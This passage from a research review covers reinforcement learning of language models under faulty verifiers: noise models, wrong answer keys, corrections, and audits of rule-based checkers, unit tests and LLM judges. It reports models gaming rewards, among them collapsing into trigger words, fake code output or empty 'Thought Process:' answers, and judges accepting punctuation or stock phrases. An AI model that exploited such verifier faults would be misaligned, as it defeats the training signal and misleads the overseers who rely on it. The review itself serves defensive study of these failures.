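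Researchers have not settled on one cause for these effects. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) reported that a temporary flaw in the early data can impair a network's final skill, and that the amount of harm depends on when the flaw starts and how long it lasts. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later explanations have shifted from early overfitting to measurable changes, such as units that stop responding and parameters that grow too large. Unresponsive units cannot fully explain the effects, because *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found much of the same behavior in simpler networks, which have no units that can switch off.

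Some apparently permanent damage may come from the learning-rate schedule. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), restarting the learning rate after a period of flawed data almost closed the gap to a network trained on clean data. Igl and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so the schedule cannot explain their results. It could matter a great deal in the HalfCheetah trust experiments, where the learning rate falls during training. The corrupted phase receives 40 percent of the run's total learning rate and the recovery phase only 9 percent, so an agent might fail to recover simply because too little of the total remained.

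*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that early data reliably impaired the learning of later data in models of up to about a billion parameters, and that larger models were less affected. As a remedy, the paper proposes mixing some of the later data into early training. Researchers have tried a similar remedy for faulty verifiers, adding occasional correct verdicts.

In a small image-classification test in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and correct rewards. They measured coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. Coverage shrank in the pretrained network but not in one that started from random parameters. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took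 to learn the rare classes. Because the early data was unbalanced rather than false, the result supports the general claim that early data has lasting effects, but doesn't show that corrupted rewards do.

Measuring coverage can also reveal damage that doesn't change the average score. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems half the time before corruption, but after recovery it always solves five and never solves the other five. Its average score is 50 percent both times. With ten attempts per problem, it would very likely solve all ten at least once before corruption, but only five after recovery.

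### What a sound recovery test would report

A sound test would run several independent agents under each of four conditions: correct rewards throughout, false rewards that later become correct, false rewards throughout, and a pause in learning while the rewards are false. The runs with false rewards throughout show whether trust or return would have risen even if the rewards had never been corrected. All four conditions need the same learning-rate schedule, and it must let the agents learn enough after the corruption ends to recover.

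| Quantity | Reference | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| True return | Clean run and paused run | Depth of the fall, time to regain a level set in advance, accumulated shortfall |
| Return in new situations | Clean run | Remaining gap at the end of training |
| Trust | Logged share of correct rewards | Calibration and AUROC within each phase |
| Internal beliefs | Clean run at the same step | Errors in the states or classes that the corruption affected |

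Some agents will not regain the set level before training ends. The experimenter should report how many, because leaving them out of the average recovery time makes the method look better than it is, especially when many agents fail to recover.

The size of each difference matters more than the number of wins, because win counts discard much of the information in the data. Each difference needs a confidence interval across independent agents. If the self-doubt controller truly won 13 of every 23 comparisons, an experimenter who counted only wins would need about 460 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that advantage.

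## Language models trained with deliberately faulty verifiers

Arithmetic and coding tasks allow a clean test of how false rewards affect a language model, because an experimenter can train the model with a deliberately faulty verifier and still measure the model's true accuracy with a correct one. In most of these studies, the model learns from every verdict at full weight, and only the experimenter knows the error rates, corrects the rewards or brings in a better verifier.

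### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad and colleagues predict from J whether a model will improve. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly. In their simplified description of GRPO, with learning rate η, this probability changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every other factor on the right is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, nothing changes on average. As long as J stays positive, random errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

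The delay can still be long. According to the equation, a verifier that reverses 20 percent of its verdicts needs about 1.9 times as much training as a perfect one to reduce wrong answers from 80 to 10 percent. To get from 10 to 1 percent, it needs about 4.5 times as much as a perfect one, because once most answers are right, most rejections are mistakes. With 40 percent of verdicts reversed, even the drop from 80 to 10 percent takes almost six times as long. Researchers who stop an experiment after a fixed number of steps can therefore mistake slow learning for permanent damage.

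Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They added random errors to the verifier and varied J from run to run. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The equation also implies that a model cannot learn to answer a prompt, even from perfect rewards, if it never produces a right answer that can be reinforced.

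### Reversed verdicts and wrong answer keys

Other studies of noisy rewards seem to contradict each other. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40 percent of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics, which leaves a J of only 0.2. Accuracy still rose from 5 to 72 percent, compared with 75 percent for a model trained on correct rewards.

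The loss was small partly because the model had little to learn. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to", without checking the answer, and peak accuracy still exceeded 70 percent. The original model scored only 5 percent but could evidently do far more mathematics, and almost any reward that encouraged it to reason would have brought out that ability. A task that the model cannot already do would be a harder test of noise tolerance.

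Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers with probability $p$. As in the earlier test with randomly reversed advantages, this makes the average advantage $1-2p$ times the correct one, or 60 percent of it at $p = 0.2$. They redrew the errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the model was not consistently rewarded for bad code on any problem.

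For Qwen3 8B, the average reward on 90 held-out problems stayed within one percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20 percent, was about two points lower at 30 percent, and dropped substantially at 40 percent. There were few runs, and the 95 percent confidence interval at 20 percent noise ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general tolerance threshold. They also added no noise to the part of the reward that penalizes answers without a code block, so the model could learn the required format at every noise level.

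How errors were clustered affected the results even when the error rate was the same. Qwen3 8B finished at 0.884 without noise. With 10 percent noise, it finished at 0.883 when whole groups were reversed and at 0.863 when answers were reversed independently. With eight answers per group, reversing whole groups leaves 90 percent of groups untouched, while reversing answers independently leaves only 43 percent untouched and creates false comparisons between answers in the rest. The figure for independent reversals comes from only two runs. J is 0.8 in both designs, so it could not have predicted a difference between them.

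Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key. They started with supposedly wrong answers produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In an earlier study, training on these answers had come within 5 percent of clean training on the MATH-500 benchmark. But eight of the 20 answers that Zhu and Kang inspected were right. They removed 16.4 percent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong.

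Training on these keys reduced accuracy by 9.0 percent on MATH-500 and by 8.5 and 10.0 percent on two sets of competition problems, compared with training on correct keys. The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 percent when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 percent when all were. It was not visible in the observed reward, which was 149 percent higher than with correct keys because the wrong keys were mistakes the model already tended to make.

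A wrong answer key does lasting harm because it causes the same error every time the question appears. Suppose a question has a wrong key, and 30 percent of the model's wrong answers match it. The verifier then rejects every right answer and accepts 30 percent of the wrong ones, so J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is −0.3. If half of the questions have such keys and the other half have perfect ones, the average J is 0.35, which looks safe, but training on half of the questions still pushes the model toward wrong answers. If the errors were instead redrawn at random each time a question appeared, every question would have the same positive J over the course of training.

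J doesn't explain all of the results, even when it is calculated for each question. When every key is wrong, J cannot be positive on any question, yet the model trained on these keys scored slightly better than the untrained one when given a single attempt per problem. It did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a model that Zhu and Kang rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Wrong keys can also teach this format, since the verifier checks the answer in the box. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys did worse than the untrained one. When the keys are random numbers, J is close to 0 and the equation predicts no systematic change, but training on them lowered accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8 percent below that of the untrained model.

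Zhu and Kang found similar damage from real mistakes in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Five larger models had 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower accuracy when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Corrections and appeals

Cai and colleagues try to correct for the verifier's errors during training. Of the two corrections described earlier, the backward one requires both the false positive and false negative rates, while the forward one requires only the false negative rate.

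They estimate FN through appeals. A rule-based verifier grades every answer, and a small language model rechecks a random fraction $q$ of those it rejects. If the small model overturns $L$ rejections, the verifier has wrongly rejected about $L/q$ answers in total. Treating the $P$ accepted answers as right, the false-negative rate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FN}} = \frac{L/q}{P + L/q}$$

For example, the verifier might accept 400 of 1,000 answers and reject 600. If the small model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and overturns 6, about 60 of the 600 rejections were wrong, and the estimated false negative rate is 60/(400 + 60), or 13 percent. Cai and colleagues keep a moving average of the estimate because the rate can change as the model learns.

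The estimate depends on the small model's accuracy. If the small model also overturned 5 percent of the correct rejections, the estimated rate would rise to about 18 percent. If it rejected the same unusual formats as the rule-based verifier, the estimate would not include those errors.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Rule-based verifier | Appeals overturn rejections | Appeals set the forward correction |
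|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

When appeals simply overturned rejections, the average fell for three of the four models, perhaps because the small model accepted some wrong answers. Using appeals to set the forward correction instead raised the average by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based verifier alone.

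This gain probably does not come from correcting the verifier's errors. When J is positive, random errors leave the average update pointing in the right direction even without correction. The forward correction replaces the rewards 1 and 0 with FN and FN − 1, which is the same as subtracting the constant 1 − FN from every reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant does not change the average policy-gradient update and matters only through features such as small batches and PPO's cap on policy changes.

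The larger change is that the corrected method no longer standardizes rewards within each group. If the verifier rejects every answer in a group, GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero, while the forward correction with FN = 0.1 gives every answer an advantage of −0.9. Cai and colleagues also found that accuracy hardly changed when they supplied a somewhat wrong value of FN, which is consistent with the loss of standardization mattering more than the estimate. Training with the same unstandardized update, but with an arbitrary constant in place of the estimate, would show whether the estimate itself helps.

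Both corrections assume that one pair of error rates applies to all answers. The verifier from the earlier example, which is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing "therefore", had an FP of 0.1 and an FN of 0. The backward correction leaves a reward of 1 unchanged and turns a reward of 0 into −0.11. A wrong answer with "therefore" still gets the same reward as a right one, and its lead over wrong answers without the word grows from 1 to 1.11. The forward correction keeps the lead at 1. Neither correction can reduce the lead, because both use only the verifier's verdict.

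Cai and colleagues tested a milder systematic error. The verifier rejected 45 percent of right answers in awkward formats and 5 percent of other right answers, and it accepted 20 percent of wrong answers. The same answer always received the same verdict. Average accuracy was 20.3 percent before training, 17.6 percent after training without correction, 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward one. But the verifier still accepted at least 55 percent of right answers in any format, so no format made wrong answers more rewarding than right ones. Uncorrected training also lowered accuracy, although Lv and colleagues saw large gains with a much lower J. Something other than the error rates, such as the way the training code scales advantages, may have contributed to the drop.

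The forward correction did not reliably help when the same keys were wrong throughout training. Zhu and Kang made half of the keys wrong and gave the correction the true noise rates, which do not identify which keys are wrong. Neither it nor four other modified algorithms improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 percent on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 percent below GRPO with correct keys.

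### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model-based verifier can make errors that depend on how an answer is written. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model, the trained model's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the verifier's rewards kept rising. A larger, 30-billion-parameter verifier led to a final score of 0.869. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each verifier and could not isolate which errors caused the difference.

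Egashira and colleagues isolated such errors by building them into verifiers one at a time. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that a program could check every answer exactly. The two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, were trained for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. Each faulty verifier applied a simple extra rule, such as accepting every answer that contained a certain word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions.

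| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
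| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mainly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect. The models stopped using the rejected formula marker and then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a correct verifier.

Egashira and colleagues also tried an extreme rule that rejected every answer in English. At first, the verifier rejected nearly all correct answers, but both models found a way around the rule and then improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. If a verifier rejected every correct answer in a subject, the model could not get around the rule and could learn nothing useful about that subject.

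Systematic false positives did more harm. With the 10 percent tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages within each group disappeared and learning stopped at a plateau. The "Certainly" rule also led to a plateau. The models began their answers with the word and mostly still calculated properly, but they had little incentive to improve.

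The "python" rule caused a collapse. The models wrote code that looked like Python, invented an output for it and gave that number as the answer, rather than just adding the word to their normal solutions. The reward had reinforced the whole approach associated with the word, and in this task that approach produced wrong answers.

The same patterns appeared when Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments from three random starting points, with two other training algorithms, and on a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the task is much simpler than most real uses, and the researchers designed the errors to be easy to describe.

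### Why the error rate does not predict the outcome

These collapses occurred even though J was never negative. The "python" verifier accepts every right answer, so FN is 0 and J is 1 − FP, which is at least 0. The equation therefore predicts that the model will improve or stay the same. It fails here because it treats all wrong answers alike. Wrong answers earned less than right ones on average, but wrong answers containing "python" earned as much as right ones.

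Egashira and colleagues instead measure whether a rewarded pattern tends to accompany good work. They call this its conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain pattern $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that answer $y$ would have under a correct verifier. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33, while one that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones has −0.33. An experimenter can calculate the conditional advantage before training from a sample of the model's answers, but needs a correct verifier and must know which pattern to look for.

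To test the measure, the researchers listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of OLMo's answers before training. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, using a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase that guaranteed a reward | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
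| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding "to the result" or "add the first" reinforced ordinary addition steps, so the model kept calculating but stopped improving early. Rewarding "reason step by" taught it to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The phrase "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared less often, and the model learned to solve the problems without using it.

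The verifiers' error rates could not have predicted these results. All four verifiers accepted at most about 15 percent of wrong answers before training, so J was at least about 0.85, yet the models trained with them ended with accuracies from 2 to 89 percent. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of only 0.5, but the model trained with it reached 87 percent.

Another result from Rad and colleagues may explain why the initial frequency matters. When several kinds of answer earn the same reward, their equations predict that the most common one will eventually replace the others, because the model produces and reinforces it more often. They apply this to different correct solutions, but it may also apply to a faulty verifier that gives a correct solution and a triggering phrase the same reward. A harmful habit that is common at the start can then become dominant,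 while a rare one may be replaced by correct arithmetic.

Frequency and conditional advantage only roughly predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues found that single words followed the pattern less consistently than phrases, and that training could collapse even when the false-positive rate started very low. The outcome also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

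A stricter verifier can do more harm than a looser one. Egashira and colleagues halved the interval of accepted wrong answers so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. This verifier accepts fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided one, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. If the right answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model has no incentive to be exact, but one that makes small errors is still safest aiming at 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the same model is safer aiming at 105, so it is rewarded for consistently overestimating.

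Making a false reward less reliable can prevent a collapse. When the verifier applied the "python" rule only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but the models did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the rule, and training was only slightly delayed. A wrong answer containing "python" earned an average of 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, whereas a right answer always earned 1, so correct arithmetic earned more reward once the model could do it well.

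The effects of several errors together can be harder to predict. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" rule with the rule against English. Qwen again switched to Chinese, which avoided the English trigger word and reduced the damage to a delay. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination, although the "Certainly" rule alone had caused only a plateau.

### Bringing in a correct verifier

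More training with the same faulty verifier cannot reliably repair these failures, so Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier at some of the training steps. Using it at every tenth step repaired most of the damage from errors that caused a plateau. With the "python" rule, occasional correct steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct verifier at every second step.

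In most cases, the models kept producing the pattern that the faulty verifier rewarded but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. This helps explain why so few steps with the correct verifier were enough for a plateau. Once every answer contains the pattern, the faulty verifier gives them all the same reward, so the model learns only from the correct verifier. A collapsing model is harder to recover because the steps with the faulty verifier keep destroying its ability to calculate before they stop having an effect.

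The faulty verifier thus ends up having almost no effect on training, but the model has not learned to distrust it. If the model later wrote some wrong answers without the trigger, the rewards would differ again, and GRPO would reinforce the trigger at full strength.

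## Errors of verifiers in actual use

Unlike the verifier that was designed to reward the word "python", verifiers in ordinary use make errors that nobody planned, so researchers have to find the errors before they can measure them. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of injected and natural verifier errors and concluded that the direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks and who built it.

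Few natural errors resemble the random flips in many experiments, because a rule-based checker or a fixed set of tests always gives the same answer the same verdict. The errors also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within groups of eight answers to the same prompt, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means the checker fails on either all eight answers or none. Real errors therefore seem to fall between the two designs that Plesner and colleagues compared, which reversed the verdicts on single answers and on whole groups. Some of the clustering may arise only because certain questions are hard.

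### Which way verifiers err

When rule-based checkers for mathematics make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. A checker may reject "180 minutes", for example, because the answer key has "3 hours". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on 8,000 answers to questions from four training datasets. GPT-4o labeled each answer as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample. Answers the checkers accepted were right more than 99 percent of the time, but on average the checkers accepted only 86 percent of the right answers. Gupta and Joshi give a range of 86 to 93 percent. On general science questions, one of the three checkers accepted only 47 percent of right answers.

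With error rates like these, most of the answers a checker rejects from a strong model may be right. If a checker accepts 86 percent of right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones, and the model is right 90 percent of the time, only 44 percent of the checker's rejections are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5 percent were right. The checker in this example would produce that share with a model that is right about 82 percent of the time.

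A checker's error rate also depends on its settings. Gupta and Joshi tested a set of answers that were all mathematically equivalent to the key, and four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of them. In the same audit, they found that a rule-based checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests more often accept wrong programs, because a few test cases can't cover every input. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Of a small model's programs that passed these tests, 15.3 percent failed a larger set with about 105 tests per exercise. Gupta and Joshi also describe an automated attacker that found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of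 real software repairs. That figure counts tasks whose tests have at least one hole, and a model in training might never find most of these holes. Stricter tests can instead reject correct programs. When language models wrote new tests to close such holes, 62 percent were defective and rejected the correct patch.

Language models used as judges often accept outputs they should reject, but there are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi collected the error rates below, which determine J.

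| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The judge and the reward model have similar values of J, but the judge errs mainly by accepting wrong answers, while the reward model errs mainly by rejecting correct ones. The reward model's true false-positive rate may be higher than measured, because the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted and perhaps easy to spot.

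### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge can do well on ordinary answers and still accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a "solution" consisting only of punctuation, a blank space or a stock opening phrase. On average across ten such responses and five datasets, Llama-3-70B accepted 81 percent, Qwen2.5-72B 67 percent, GPT-4o 15 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet 12 percent and o1 6 percent. The rates differed widely between subjects. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted under 1 percent on a general question set and 28 percent on competition mathematics. Newer judges may do better.

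An ordinary audit would not have exposed the problem. On 500 answers that a language model had written normally, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.88 compared with 0.90.

Larger judges were not reliably safer, as Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 13 percent of the empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own result with the key, instead of checking the response. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on one mathematics dataset from 79 to 3 percent, which supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues, using a different prompt and different attacks, fooled the same model only about 1 percent of the time. A judge's error rate thus depends on its prompt, and an engineer who changes the prompt has to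 measure the rate again.

### Training with natural errors

False rejections by rule-based checkers appear to lower the trained model's accuracy by a few points. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO. The best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0 with a rule-based checker alone and 57.3 when a small language model rechecked the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar gap, 51.8 against 54.5, from another comparison. Rechecking does not always help, as Cai and colleagues found when they tested appeals.

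Leaky unit tests did little measurable harm in Zhang's experiment. Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used extra tests. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 new exercises, which Zhang scored with extra tests, the models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind.

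This is less reassuring than it seems, because training with either reward improved the model only slightly. Accuracy on the new exercises rose by about two points, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the gain. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, about three quarters of the gain.

The model also did not learn to exploit the tests. About 15 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. In 800-step runs with two other small models, the share of rewarded programs that failed did not grow either, although the check for one of them could easily have missed a modest rise. The model did have an opportunity to learn exploitation, because in about 12 percent of the groups with any accepted program, all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the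 extra tests.

A likely reason is that each gap in the tests affected only one exercise. A model that learns to write "Certainly" can collect the false reward on every question, but a faulty program that passes one exercise's three tests earns nothing on the others. Of the injected errors in the previous section, wrong answer keys are the closest match, but they reject the right answer, while tests with gaps usually accept it.

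Judges have produced more serious failures. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recognize right answers that the rule-based checker had missed. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on existing answers but worse as a source of reward. Its recall on the missed answers rose from 49 to 62 percent, and its precision from 68 to 73 percent. But after about 450 training iterations with this judge, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the model being trained fell. The model had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

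The version before fine-tuning had produced the score of 57.3 without any such collapse, though it accepted 24 percent of empty symbols in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this fault. They also tried a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

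Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem with empty answers when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B judging its answers. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its policy moved sharply away from the original model. On 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of its outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge still rated about 90 percent of the outputs correct, so the collapse was not visible in the reward.

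They responded by training new judges on 160,000 graded answers and another 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong. The smaller judge accepted only 0.1 percent of the empty responses and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. Gupta and Joshi point out that the tests were all offline, with no model learning to get around the judges.

Collapse also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs against another judge collapsed on a mathematics dataset, mostly into empty outputs. Retraining that judge on known triggers prevented the collapses, but another search found new triggers that the retrained judge accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. The evidence on training is also narrow, since of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

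### Error rates that drift

A verifier's error rate can also depend on the strength of the model that writes the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judges caught weak models' mistakes much more often than strong models' mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that one judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model it judged grew stronger.

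After a drop this large, an estimate of how far to trust the judge, made before training, would be badly wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers throughout training, and the model improves until 80 percent of its answers are right. An engineer who still relied on the old rejection rate would misjudge all three quantities below.

| | With the old rate, 0.68 | With the new rate, 0.17 |
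|---|---|---|
| J | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Calibrated trust in an acceptance | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Calibrated trust in a rejection | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The verifier's acceptances remain fairly trustworthy only because most of the model's answers are right. Right and wrong answers now receive almost the same reward.

Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognize right answers less often on hard problems, while their ability to catch wrong ones shows no clear trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that 49 percent of right answers were rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent in the easiest. Moving a model to harder problems during training can therefore raise the false-negative rate even if the judge stays the same.

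This evidence compares different models rather than stages of one model's training, and the judges had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that verifiers with a key drift during training. Huang and colleagues offer some support, since their rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Other kinds of reward have been seen to drift during training. When a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 percent. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another run, which used the model's own most common answer as the key, reward accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

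A verifier's errors do not always drift during training. Zhang used 16 programs written before training to estimate how often each exercise's tests passed wrong programs. The exercises with the highest estimates were largely the ones that later gave the most false rewards (rank correlation 0.80). The false rewards were probably easier to predict because the set of tests was fixed and the model was small and changed little.

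### Errors that nobody counts

Every error rate in these audits comes from comparing the verifier's judgments with a reference, which is GPT-4o, extra tests or human graders. If the verifier and the reference both accept a wrong answer, the audit counts it as right. Zhang's figure of 15.3 percent, for example, leaves out any wrong program that passed both sets of tests.

Errors in the reference can also make a verifier look worse than it is. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main experiment that failed the extra tests and confirmed only 48 percent as wrong, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 61 percent. Many of the others failed for reasons such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the exercise did not allow. Under Zhang's first classification rules, the share was 69 percent, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

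Checking a random sample by hand gives an independent estimate of how often a verifier accepts wrong answers, but it can miss rare faults. If an engineer finds no errors among 300 randomly chosen accepted answers, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of accepted answers are wrong. A pattern that fools the verifier and appears in one accepted answer in 10,000 would be missing from her sample 97 percent of the time, and training could then make it common. Deliberate attacks are better at finding such patterns, but they can't establish how many remain or which ones a model will discover.

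Training by itself mostly exposes verifier faults that have obvious symptoms. The failure Zhao and colleagues found was easy to notice because the model had stopped answering questions. If a judge instead rewarded long, plausible solutions with a subtle mistake, the answers might keep their normal length while the reward rose as it does in successful training. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent obvious failures.
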